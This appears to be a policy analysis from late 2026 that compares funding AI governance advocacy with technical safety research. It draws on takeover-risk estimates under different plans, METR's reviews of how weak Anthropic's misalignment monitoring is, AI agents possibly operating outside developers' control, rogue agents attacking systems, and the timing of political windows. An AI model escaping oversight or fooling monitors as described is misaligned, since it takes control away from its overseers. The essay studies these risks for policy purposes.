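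A funder gains little extra by paying for both at once, because the campaign raises the law's chance of passing by only 5 percentage points. In the first row, that raises the expected value of the research from 0.005 to 0.0055. The threefold gain goes to people who fund research after the law passes, or who have good reason to expect it to pass without their help.

The same arithmetic applies to research on reducing costs. If $5 million bought a 20% chance of making one finished method cheap enough to raise its use from 25% to 50%, that would also be worth 0.005 point. All these figures are invented. The example assumes that a campaign would add five points to the law's chances, so a funder who expects it to add half a point should divide the campaign column by ten.

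### Greenblatt's estimates

In a post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt tentatively estimated how much political will might reduce the risk of an AI takeover. His scenarios differ in how hard governments and companies try to prevent one. In Plan D, which is close to the present, perhaps ten people inside each company are trying to put safety measures in place. Plan A involves a strong international agreement, with real enforcement and a slowdown. He put the risk of takeover at about 45% under Plan D and 7% under Plan A.

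In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a non-profit known for its scenario *AI 2027*, published a detailed account of how Plan A might go, which Greenblatt wrote with five others. He has since raised the lower figure, for Plan A, to about 19%, which makes the reduction 58%. Getting down to 7% would take a nearly ideal version of the plan.

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a scenario in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow down, and they hold back superintelligence until 2040. The announcement presents this as a recommendation, not a prediction. A commenter there objects that it assumes the hardest political step, that leaders will have accepted the safety community's view of AI by 2028.

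Eli Lifland, another co-author, compared the plans in a supplement. The table shows his estimates of takeover risk if governments or companies attempt each plan from early 2029, and the range of odds that five co-authors gave for each plan happening. The figures come from Hamamoto (2026), *What Is AI 2040?*, a consultant's guide written with AI help.

| Plan | Risk of takeover if attempted | Odds that it happens |
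|---|---|---|
| A: verified international slowdown | 28% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage China's AI projects to gain time | 50% | 8–15% |
| C+: slow down through domestic rules | 55% | 8–25% |
| C: the leading company gives up part of its lead | 60% | 10–20% |
| D: race at nearly full speed | 75% | 25–50% |

Lifland is "very much not confident" in the exact numbers, but he is confident that Plan A is much better than B, C or D. The authors' estimates of takeover risk under Plan D range widely, from Greenblatt's 45% to 90% from Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project. Advocates most often quote the figures from Greenblatt, the most optimistic of the authors.

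These estimates compare whole worlds, but the value of one more advocate depends on how much their work changes the odds of getting one world instead of another. By Greenblatt's revised figures, moving from Plan D to Plan A lowers risk by 26 points. A $5 million campaign would match the invented programmes above if it raised the chance of that move by about one in 5,000. If it raised the chance by one in 500,000, it would be worth a hundredth as much. Nobody has evidence that could distinguish these two cases. The authors' odds for Plan A aren't stable either. Kokotajlo soon revised his, according to Lawfare, and he gave a range of 5% to 20% in a July interview with Luisa Rodriguez (summarised in Rodriguez and Cox 2026).

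The 26 points aren't all due to policy, either. Lifland assumes that Plan A allows about a million researcher-years of safety work, compared with 200 under Plan D. If that work produced nothing useful, the agreement would postpone the danger without removing much of it. An equally generous estimate for research would assume a success such as a cheap and reliable alignment method, which might also remove 20 or 30 points under Plan D. A small research programme would then need only a tiny chance of finding such a method to look as good as policy work.

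The United States and China would be more likely to sign such an agreement if AI had already frightened them or if their leaders were unusually careful. Some of the lower risk in a world with the agreement would come from that fright or care, so a campaign that won a signature without either would reduce risk by less. A campaign may also lead to a different policy from the one it sought. An advocate who convinces a president that superintelligence is near and dangerous might get Plan B, which the authors think carries a high risk of war.

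The comparison also depends on who needs the will to act. Greenblatt puts the risk under Plan C at about 20%, barely above his revised figure for Plan A, although Plan C needs no treaty or new law. The two numbers come from different parts of the project and may not rest on the same assumptions. If they are comparable, he expects most of the improvement to come from having a responsible company in the lead that is willing to use that lead for safety. Lifland's figures suggest the reverse, since his risk estimate falls 15 points from Plan D to Plan C and another 32 from Plan C to Plan A. Someone who shares Greenblatt's view might do more good inside a leading company than in a legislature.

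Even he may not hold that view firmly. In the draft roadmap for Plan C, he and Larsen call takeover "arguably the most likely outcome", and Larsen puts the probability at about 70%.

### Technical AI governance

Technical AI governance, which makes rules possible to write, check or enforce, doesn't fit on either side of the comparison. It requires the skills of a safety researcher, but its main user may be a regulator or a treaty inspector.

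Much of the technical research consists of evaluations, which test what a model can do and how it behaves. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment that METR, a non-profit evaluator, ran in February and March 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The assessment examined whether AI agents working inside these companies might start operating outside their developers' control. A company can use the findings to fix its own safeguards, and a legislature can use the same methods to decide what a law should require. If a required test misses half of all dangerous models, a better test could as much as double the law's effect without any change to its wording.

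Plan A also depends heavily on verification, which would let the United States and China check on each other without trusting each other. Owners of large data centres would first declare their chips, and inspectors would visit. Engineers would then fit devices that confirm a data centre is running existing models and not training new ones. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the writer Scott Alexander, who worked on the scenario, estimates that inspectors could track 98.5% of existing chips. The team calculates that a cheater would need more than a decade to turn the untracked chips into a decisive advantage. Diplomats can't sensibly agree to limit training until somebody has built such devices and shown that they are hard to fool.

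Technical governance has several of the advantages of ordinary research. Its results accumulate and seldom provoke opposition, and an evaluation is useful even if Congress never passes a law. Unused methods are also less of a problem for it, because part of its purpose is to show whether companies are using them. These advantages help explain why 80,000 Hours gave enthusiasm for this work as a reason for putting governance first in 2024. Any comparison of policy work with technical research should settle beforehand which field gets credit for technical governance, because counting evaluators under one field instead of the other could reverse the result.

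Its weak point is access, because an evaluator who relies on a company's permission can look only where the company allows and publish only what it approves. Two of METR's later reports on Anthropic show how much these limits can matter.

### How far technical assurance reaches

Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, is an unusually detailed public attempt to show that a leading company's models are safe enough. The company argues that its models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, and that severe misalignment is very unlikely to run through all of a model's behaviour unnoticed. For narrower forms of misalignment, it argues that its monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe. It also lists ways it could be wrong, including that models may recognise tests more often than it believes and that their abilities may change suddenly as the models grow.

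In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July. They agreed mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect the risk if it were higher.

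The review was fairly light and based only on the internal version of Anthropic's report. But that version included examples missing from the public one, and these made the reviewers think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review and did neither.

A company can argue that its model is safe because the model couldn't cause a catastrophe or because it wouldn't. METR was mostly persuaded by the first argument, which weakens as models become more capable. Technical research can't yet provide much support for the second, at least for the company that has published the most detailed argument. This suggests that research is still needed alongside enforcement. Nobody currently knows how to prove that a model is aligned, so companies couldn't comply with a law that required it.

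The finding about monitoring supports the opposite view, since better monitoring is the sort of known measure that a company could apply now if it spent more on it. Jurkovic and colleagues therefore give some support both to people who want better methods and to people who want companies to use existing ones. If the first group is right about the more serious gap, slowing down also becomes more valuable, because it gives researchers time to close that gap before models become capable enough for it to matter.

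### When AI does the research

AI systems already do part of AI research, and how soon they do most of it affects the choice between policy and technical research more than anything in the invented example. Outsiders cannot easily tell how far this has gone. In November METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic gave it extensive access to private data. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Researchers at both organisations were still quite unsure how to interpret the evidence.

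The same day, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models had been low. But it thought those models could plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research by then. If an outside reviewer with this much access can't tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, that threshold would be hard to write into law.

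The most obvious effect of automation is to make an ordinary year of human research less valuable. Suppose, to invent another example, that AI systems do the equivalent of 1,000 researcher-years of safety work in 2029, and half of it is usable. A funder who pays for ten researcher-years today, on questions the AI systems could answer, saves those systems about a week of work in 2029. If the ten researchers instead find a way to raise the usable share from 50% to 55%, they add 50 researcher-years of usable work. A law or agreement that delays more capable models by a month while safety work continues adds about 42.

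So automation makes research more valuable if it helps make AI's own safety work trustworthy, and less valuable if AI will soon do it faster. It also makes policy that provides time and computing power for AI's safety work more valuable. Greenblatt and Larsen expect progress to depend eventually on how quickly people can understand and check what the AI systems produce, which is a reason to work on checking now. If they are right, the month of delay may be worth more than the example suggests, because it also gives human reviewers another month.

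AI doesn't speed up governments as much as it speeds up technical research. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) calls this mismatch "asymmetric acceleration". An AI system can draft a bill in minutes, but legislators still have to read it, trust the people behind it and find a majority. Under Plan D, Lifland expects only about a year between AI that automates coding and AI capable of taking over. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it became law. If a government waited for automated coding before passing such an act, everything except the emergency powers would probably come too late. Automation therefore makes early policy work more valuable, but work begun after automation has started may have very little value.

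AI could also make agreements easier. The roadmap by Greenblatt and Larsen includes using AI labour to design verification devices, search for secret projects, and monitor a data centre while telling the other side only whether the centre's owner is complying. People can check much of this work by having one team attack what another has built. Arguments about whether a superintelligent system would stay loyal to its makers are harder to check. Technical governance may therefore benefit from automation sooner than the deeper parts of alignment research.

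Some proposals would use law to increase the resources available for safety research. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project suggested, as one option among several, requiring American developers to give a minimum share of their computing power, perhaps 25%, to safety work open to outside scrutiny. Kokotajlo told a Senate subcommittee in September that leading companies use about half of their computing power for AI research and development, and that cutting this to something like 10% would slow the race and free capacity for safety work and other uses. According to Hamamoto, Plan D assumes that developers devote a small share to safety, with 1% as the minimum. No philanthropic budget could buy a rise from 1% to 25% across the industry. But companies would have an incentive to relabel ordinary product work as safety research, so a required minimum would need auditors who can tell the difference.

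## Do policy windows close for good or come back?

Leicht and Whittlestone advise safety advocates to spend quiet years preparing for the next surge of political interest. That is good advice only if another surge comes while a law could still help. Funders can let one opening pass if they expect another within a few years, but they have no reason to save resources for later if they think the present opening is the last, or that governments will soon lose the practical means of restraining AI.

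### What political scientists found about attention

The economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle" in *Up and Down with Ecology*, a 1972 essay on environmental politics. In this cycle, experts worry about a problem for years while the public ignores it. Then a dramatic event alarms people, who at first feel sure the country can fix the problem quickly. They gradually learn what a solution would cost, and that many of them benefit from whatever is causing the problem. Interest declines, and the problem enters a long period of neglect with occasional revivals.

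Downs's cycle fits AI from 2023 to 2025 fairly well, though he based it on his own impressions of issues such as pollution and poverty rather than on measurements. He expected the agencies founded at the peak of attention to outlast it, as the American and British AI institutes have done. He thought the environment would fade more slowly than most issues because pollution threatened nearly everyone and voters could blame a small number of polluters. Much the same is true of advanced AI and the few companies that build it. Political scientists later checked the cycle against changes in the organisation of the US federal government. Activity in a policy area usually peaked with public concern or just after it, which suggests that an AI law is most likely during a surge or soon afterwards.

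Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) uses news coverage and congressional testimony to compare four kinds of events that start such surges: earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. The Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989 ended more than a decade of deadlock over who should pay for spills, and Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act the next year. Hurricanes did enormous damage but changed policy little, because hardly any organised experts were pressing Congress for better preparation. Engineers and geologists, however, used each earthquake to promote proposals they had already written. After the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979, organised supporters and opponents of nuclear power argued a great deal, but no law comparable to the Oil Pollution Act followed. AI now has organised groups on both sides, so the nuclear case is probably the closest comparison.

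*Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), by Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, traces nuclear power, pesticides, smoking and other subjects through decades of press coverage and congressional hearings. Policy on a subject would barely change for years while a small group of officials and companies controlled it. It then changed quickly once critics had changed how people saw the subject and had found a court, committee or state government willing to act. Baumgartner and Jones later found a similar pattern in federal spending, where most yearly changes are tiny and a few are huge.

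On their account, several years of failed AI bills are weak evidence of what will happen the next year. A burst of change could also help the AI industry. They found that waves of enthusiasm for a technology create institutions that protect it long after the enthusiasm fades. Congress has already come close to blocking state AI laws without replacing them.

All this research gives reasons to expect interest in AI to return, but it doesn't say how long the wait will be.

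### Nineteen days in the Senate

In June 2026, when Obernolte and Trahan released their draft bill, Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal* described the window for congressional action that year as closing. By September it had reopened, after a researcher resigned from Anthropic with a warning that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

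Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported on September 10 that the warning had jolted lawmakers. Her sources thought only one bill had a chance of passing before 2027. Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, was writing it with two Republicans, Senate Majority Leader John Thune and Senate Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz. They hoped to introduce it as early as the following week.

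The bill had some advantages. Thune had great influence over what reached the Senate floor, and he and Klobuchar had taken similar legislation through committee in the previous Congress. Companies and advocacy groups were already commenting on the draft. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, also committed OpenAI to working with Congress on mandatory national safety rules.

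The negotiators were considering a "duty of care" for AI developers. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), the commerce secretary could have demanded proof that a company was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the draft would also have let the government block unsafe models and would have overridden state AI laws.

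Within a day of the first hopeful report, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described a dispute over how far the bill should go. Most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate, so the sponsors needed both Democrats who wanted strict rules and Republicans who wanted light ones. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, was not part of the talks and opposed overriding state laws if the federal standard was weak. Bernie Sanders was preparing a bill to ban superintelligence and pause AI development.

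The president and the House leadership didn't want any law. Trump called the danger a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said the companies could police themselves. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that he also signalled the House would do nothing on AI before a six-week recess that ran past the election. Several Republican senators told Roll Call that their party had not discussed AI regulation in any depth at its September 15 policy lunch.

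On September 16, Everett and Gold (2026) called the window for action before the midterms "essentially shut" in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*. By September 29 the talks had stalled, and *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) quoted Cruz expressing frustration that the parties still had no agreement. Any committee vote would have to wait until after the election. Senator Mark Warner made a narrower attempt with an AI safety bill of his own, but a Republican objection stopped it (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*).

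Anthropic may have contributed to the delay. *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) reported that the company was on the defensive in October over its own proposed legislation. Newsquawk (2026), a financial news service, relayed a Punchbowl report that disagreements with Anthropic had put a nearly finished Senate deal on hold. The Newsquawk item is weak evidence because it is a one-line secondhand account and Cruz gave a different explanation.

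The reports went from momentum to a standstill in nineteen days. The senators had a triggering event, a draft and a powerful sponsor, which is more than most issues ever get, but they ran out of time before they could agree on the content. Trump signed his accord with six AI companies on the day the standstill was reported, so the White House was still willing to act when the Senate was stuck.

### What reopened it

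New AI capabilities changed attitudes in the White House first. After Anthropic announced Mythos in April, Bullock found the shift most noticeable among Trump administration officials. Mythos wasn't enough to win over Congress, though. Only two months later, Semafor wrote that time was running out there.

Incidents seem to have prompted more action in Congress. In July, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down dangerous models. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), an article on the website of Lieu's office, says they introduced it days after OpenAI disclosed a security incident involving two of its models. In September, Hawley and Blumenthal cited attacks by rogue AI agents when they asked for a vote on a testing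 bill they had introduced the year before.

The Anthropic resignation best explains the timing of the Senate talks. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) repeats Semafor's account that the resignation largely motivated the Klobuchar bill. Other current and former Anthropic and OpenAI employees spoke out at about the same time, and Solender counts several new bipartisan efforts in the week that followed.

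These causes overlap. Much less capable AI agents could not have broken into other organisations' systems, and without those break-ins, the employees' warnings would have sounded less credible. If the resignation had happened in 2024, it might have been only a brief news story.

Advocacy's role in this sequence is harder to see. A public resignation is a kind of advocacy, but a foundation can't plan one. Advocates and congressional staff can have legislation ready, and several of the September proposals were older bills that suddenly got attention. This fits Kingdon's view that people with a solution can prepare for a surge of attention but can't create one. Campaigns could still have played a larger role, since nobody has measured whether members of Congress whom advocates had already briefed reacted differently to the same news.

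### Concern and priority in the polls

The accounts of September's talks credit the incidents and the employees, not opinion polls. Polls are more relevant to whether the interest will last. The national surveys that Hendrix collected measure concern, but people who tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast can still vote on other issues, such as grocery prices.

An NBC exit poll from the November midterms comes closer to measuring how high a priority AI is for voters. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to the groups in AI politics, reports that 56% of voters in the poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. This appears to contradict Leicht's claim that people don't vote on AI safety.

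The poll is weaker evidence against him than it looks. Voters could name any number of major factors, so the answer does not show where AI ranked among them. The question also combined AI with data centres, which many people dislike for their electricity use and local effects. Gage reports that voters went against the industry on 40 of 41 local ballot measures about data centres. Someone who votes against a data centre may have no opinion on engineered pathogens or loss of control over AI.

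Journalists disagree about how much AI affected the election results. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* credits the Democratic victories partly to voters' anxiety about AI and technology. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks AI did not decide people's votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Even if one of these views is right about AI in general, it doesn't show whether concern about catastrophic risk influenced any voters.

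### The new Congress and the veto

The election changed the prospects for an AI law, whether or not AI was the deciding issue. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January. They can then open investigations, bargain over spending and block Trump's nominees (Franzen, 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*).

The morning after the election, Hashim predicted that Congress would pass a frontier AI law in the first few months of 2027. He expected it to be stronger than the FRONTIER Act then before the House, with tough safety standards, mandatory testing and government approval of the most powerful models. On early counts, the Democrats might have 56 senators, so they would need only four Republicans to reach 60 votes.

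Trump could veto a bill even if it got the 60 votes it needed in the Senate, and Congress would then need two thirds of each house to override him. With 56 senators and 261 representatives, the highest totals Hashim thought possible, Democrats would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and 29 in the House, assuming every member votes and no Democrat defects.

The two main forecasts therefore differ mostly over Trump. Londono expects the threat of a veto to push Congress towards light rules. Hashim thinks Trump may sign a strong bill, because he hates losing and may get rid of the advisers who led the party to defeat, and because AI companies will tone down their opposition. Some evidence from before the election supports Hashim. In September, Thune said Trump was "not really dug in" against guardrails (Kight, 2026, *Thune believes Trump is willing to listen on AI guardrails*). Londono can point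 to what Trump has signed. The June order expressly disclaimed compulsory licensing, and the September accord is voluntary.

Past surges of interest offer examples for both sides. Casey Newton, who writes the technology newsletter Platformer, warned after the election that years of alarm about social media after 2016 never led Congress to regulate it meaningfully, which left most of the regulation to judges and juries (summarised in Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms*, 2026). This move from a deadlocked legislature to the courts is the kind of shift Baumgartner and Jones describe. Solender's more hopeful precedent is the Congress that passed bipartisan laws on infrastructure, semiconductors and guns after the January 6 attack and the worst of the pandemic. However, President Biden wanted all three laws, so none had to overcome opposition from the White House.

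### The means of restraint

Even if politicians keep coming back to AI, they may be able to do less each time. In *The Closing Window*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML, Barnett (2026) asks whether governments will still be able to restrain AI development when they want to. Barnett works at MIRI, which hopes governments will soon want to restrain it.

He starts from a plan in which governments would ban training runs above a set amount of computing and move all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres. They would also track new chips, restrict research that undermines the limit, and inspect one another. People could keep using existing models.

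The plan depends on the fact that training a model is harder to hide than running one. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but only a few are needed to run it afterwards. Governments therefore need to stop a catastrophically dangerous model before anyone trains it. Barnett includes models that could automate AI research in this category, since they might produce dangerous successors. Deleting such a model after training wouldn't be enough, because ordinary training leaves copies on many chips and no government can yet prove to a rival that it has destroyed them all.

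Barnett describes 15 developments that could ruin the plan and judges how easily governments could reverse each one. The table counts his verdicts.

| Kind of development | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losing track of chips or of what they are doing | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Training limits that stop working | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Dangerous models that already exist | 0 | 0 | 3 |
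| Political obstacles | 3 | 2 | 0 |

The five developments in the last column, those judged almost impossible to reverse, are all technical. The political obstacles are easier to reverse, since companies can lose influence and governments that refuse inspections can change their minds. These are one researcher's judgements, but they explain how someone can accept that political interest comes and goes and still think that time is running out.

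Algorithmic progress is one of those five. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year, with the high figure coming from MIRI. If a model needs 100,000 chips today, someone could train its equivalent in the same time on 100 chips after a little over six years at the slow rate, or about 20 months at the fast rate. The slow rate would leave several more chances to legislate, and the fast rate perhaps one.

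Chips are spreading too. Most AI computing power is still in relatively few large data centres, but Barnett worries about the absolute number of chips elsewhere, because enough of them would make a hidden training run possible. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues that building controls into chips is practical while few factories make advanced ones, and that the number of factories will not stay small indefinitely.

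*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) found that only very tight limits on computing would slow algorithmic progress dramatically. Barnett therefore expects that governments will need to limit research as well as chips if they want to restrain AI for more than a few months. Limits on research would be harder to enforce than limits on chips, and probably harder to pass.

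His argument matters most to people who want strict, verified limits. He grants that his measures are less useful to governments that will accept much less certainty, for instance by relying on lawsuits or companies' own safety reports. A disclosure law like California's works about as well when many chips are untracked as when they are tracked.

It is also hard to know when the deadline falls. Barnett says there are no clear points of no return, and concludes that governments should act early. But without a visible threshold, nobody can show that it is near, and someone could have made the same argument ten years ago. His recommendations are more persuasive because they would impose little burden. He wants governments to require location trackers in new AI chips, keep chipmaking concentrated, fund better monitoring, make companies report on their models' abilities, and start exchanging information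 with rivals. These steps would be worth taking even if the danger of losing the option were fairly small.

The same advances that make politicians willing to act can also leave them unable to. *The closing window for AI governance*, from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, suggests that meaningful international cooperation may become possible only after incidents serious enough to force leaders to act. If it takes a catastrophically dangerous model to cause such an incident, governments will become willing to stop these models only once someone has already built one. In the summer of 2026, much smaller incidents were enough to start serious talks in the Senate, which gives some reason for hope.

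### When it pays to wait

If a dollar spent on policy does one unit of good in a quiet year and five in an open window, then a dollar that a funder saves in a quiet year is worth five units multiplied by the chance that a usable window opens in time. Saving beats spending now only if that chance is more than 20%.

A 20% chance is easy to meet over a long period. The first window opened in 2023 and the next in 2026, so as an example, the table assumes that windows open every three years on average and are equally likely to open at any moment. Two openings are far too few to establish such a rate. The table shows the chance that at least one window opens before it is too late for policy to matter. The last column counts only windows that leave another 18 months for a law to take effect, as most of the SAFE AI Act would need.

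| Time left | Chance of a window | Chance of a window with 18 months to spare |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 28% | 0% |
| 2 years | 49% | 15% |
| 3 years | 63% | 39% |
| 5 years | 81% | 69% |
| 10 years | 96% | 94% |

Saving for a measure that can take effect immediately, such as an emergency order, is worthwhile if more than about eight months remain. Saving for a law that takes 18 months to take effect is worthwhile only if more than about 26 months remain. Someone who expects AI to be training its own successors by next summer, and thinks policy will be useless after that, should save nothing for such a law.

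Few people are that sure of the date. A funder who thinks one year and ten years are equally likely should average the two chances in the last column, which gives 47%, rather than use the chance for the average date. On those numbers, saving is still the better choice. Short timelines are a reason not to save only for a funder who is fairly confident in them.

Preparation changes the sum in a different way. A saved dollar may not do five units of good if nobody has drafted a bill or met the committee's staff when the window opens. Say that money does only two units in a window without preparation. The chance needed to justify saving then rises to 50%. Now say that $1 million of drafting and training in the quiet years would bring another $4 million back up to five units per dollar. A funder with $5 million has these choices:

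| Plan | Good done if a window opens | Good done if none opens | Chance needed to beat spending now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spend it all now | 5 | 5 | – |
| Save it all without preparing | 10 | 0 | 50% |
| Spend $1 million preparing and save the rest | 20 | 0 | 25% |

In this example, preparing costs a fifth of the money and doubles the return from a window, so it is always better than simply saving. But if training staff and drafting a bill take a year, the funder won't be ready for a window that opens in three months. The figures are invented, and real preparation might raise the return by much less.

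December 2026 doesn't look like a quiet period, though. Three federal proposals exist, and a Congress that wants to regulate AI takes office in January. If the window is already open, a dollar does five units of good today, and saving it for a later window that is no better can't do more good and may do less. Saving would then make sense only for money that advocates couldn't use well in the coming months, or for funders who expect a much better window later.

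### Evidence that would settle it

The next Congress will be the best test of whether renewed interest can produce a law. If it passes binding rules for frontier AI and Trump signs them, the failure of September 2026 will look like a delay. If large majorities and a string of incidents still haven't produced a law by the end of 2027, both Newton's comparison with social media and the case against saving money for later windows in Congress will look much stronger.

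A year without a frightening new model or a serious attack would also be useful evidence. If hearings and negotiations continued through it, interest in AI would no longer depend on shocks. Pollsters could ask voters to rank catastrophic AI risk, separately from data centres, against other issues both before and after the next incident.

Testing Barnett's claim requires different evidence. Researchers could estimate each year how much computing it takes to reach a fixed level of AI ability, and governments could try to count the AI chips outside known data centres. If the computing required falls about threefold a year and most chips are accounted for, governments could wait for another political opening. If it falls closer to sixtyfold a year, a treaty based on counting chips would have to come within the next year or two.

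## What did the arrival of new actors do to the value of extra effort?

Anyone funding AI policy work now joins a much more crowded field than in 2022, as companies, trade groups, campaign committees and new safety organisations have all arrived. These newcomers can make extra effort worth more or less, depending on whether they duplicate the work, add something different or oppose it.

### Who arrived

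The rush of new actors came earliest in Washington. OpenSecrets, a non-profit that compiles American lobbying disclosures, counted 158 organisations lobbying the federal government on AI in 2022, more than 450 in 2023 and 648 in 2024. A hospital chain that mentions AI once in a filing counts the same as OpenAI. Lobbyists also don't have to disclose whether they want more regulation or less, so the figures can't be divided into allies and opponents.

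The balance between industry and civil society is easier to see in Brussels. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, looked at 97 meetings on AI that senior European Commission officials held in 2023. Industry had 84 of them, civil society 12 and academics one. Google alone had ten. By 2025 the group counted the equivalent of 890 full-time lobbyists on EU digital policy, compared with 720 members of the European Parliament. However, digital policy covers much more than AI, and the civil society groups in the 2023 meetings may not have been there to discuss catastrophic risk.

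The safety side is small by comparison. In 2025 Stephen McAleese estimated that about 500 people in roughly 45 organisations worked on AI safety governance worldwide. Brundage's 2017 list had eight entries. The two lists use different criteria, but the field has clearly grown several times over.

Campaign money came last. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that wants light regulation and a federal AI law that overrides state ones, launched in August 2025. Its main donors are the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, followed within months. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million. Anthropic has given millions more to a non-profit linked to Public First, on the condition that none of it is spent on elections.

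The industry network held much of its money back and spent less than its opponents, although observers had expected it to have far more to spend. Brad Carson, who founded Public First, told NOTUS that the other side had $100 million to his side's $50 million, but that most of the public supported his side and hardly anyone supported the other. By November 6, Gage reports, AI-focused super PACs had spent $72.3 million, of which $27.9 million came from the industry side and $44.4 million from its opponents.

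These totals are approximate. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) cites another tracker that put the spending at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. In mid-October, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) gave a total of $28.4 million for Leading the Future and its affiliates, slightly more than the figure Gage gave three weeks later for the whole industry side.

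These figures exclude state elections, where Meta has been the big spender. Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026) reported that Meta had put $45 million into one super PAC to fight state AI bills and was putting $65 million into two others.

The $44.4 million total also covers groups with rather different aims. Gage separates AI safety groups from "AI populists", whose members care more about jobs, data centres and the power of large companies. She puts two newer super PACs, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, among the populists, while Hashim and Irwin call both safety PACs. Someone worried about engineered pathogens can't assume that all of this money will support their goals.

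### Green-Lowe's count of researchers and advocates

The most detailed count of people working on the American safety side comes from Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group that has since closed. In his 2025 series *An Activist View of AI Governance*, he estimated that the United States had the equivalent of 202.5 full-time AI governance researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or about 3.6 researchers for every advocate.

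Green-Lowe went through the public websites of the organisations he knew and looked up some of their staff on LinkedIn. He counted people with titles such as "researcher", "fellow" or "policy analyst" as researchers, and people in government relations or communications as advocates. He classified managers and support staff by what their organisation did. He left out government employees, most professors, people working on technical alignment, and anyone who wanted to leave decisions about AI entirely to the companies.

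Some of his exclusions change the ratio of researchers to advocates. He omitted the 22 staff of Epoch AI, which forecasts AI progress, and counting them as researchers would raise the ratio to 4.0. He also omitted his own ten colleagues, and counting them all as advocates would lower it to 3.1. He left out three British organisations with a total of 64 research posts, and adding those posts but no British advocates would raise it to 4.8.

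Relying on job titles is a bigger weakness, because a "fellow" may spend half the week in congressional offices. Green-Lowe tried to correct for this by assuming that every researcher spends a tenth of their time on advocacy and is half as effective at it as a professional. That gives about 180 researchers and 65 advocates, a ratio of 2.8 to one. But the one-tenth figure is a guess, and a few think tanks whose researchers regularly brief officials could change the result.

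Nobody else can easily check the count either. He made snap judgements about who worked on AI governance, and he kept the list private because some organisations prefer not to advertise their interest in catastrophic risk. He also had a reason to find a shortage of advocates, since the series opens with an appeal for donations to his own group. These problems don't make it likely that advocates outnumbered researchers in 2025, but they do make the figure of 3.6 less precise than it looks. The figure also predates the super PAC campaigns of 2026.

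### When allies help each other

Extra work is usually less valuable when allies are already doing the same thing. If five groups have already explained loss of control to a senator's adviser, a sixth briefing with the same slides will probably add little. The logarithmic curve describes this ordinary case of diminishing returns.

Allies who do different work can raise the value of extra effort. Green-Lowe compares researchers to surveyors and advocates to carpenters. A surveyor is very useful to a crew of 100 carpenters, because all of them build faster on a well-planned site, but a crew of two would gain much more from another carpenter than from another surveyor. He thinks AI governance has too many researchers, and he would assign perhaps 10% or 20% of the field to drafting laws and most of the rest to promoting them.

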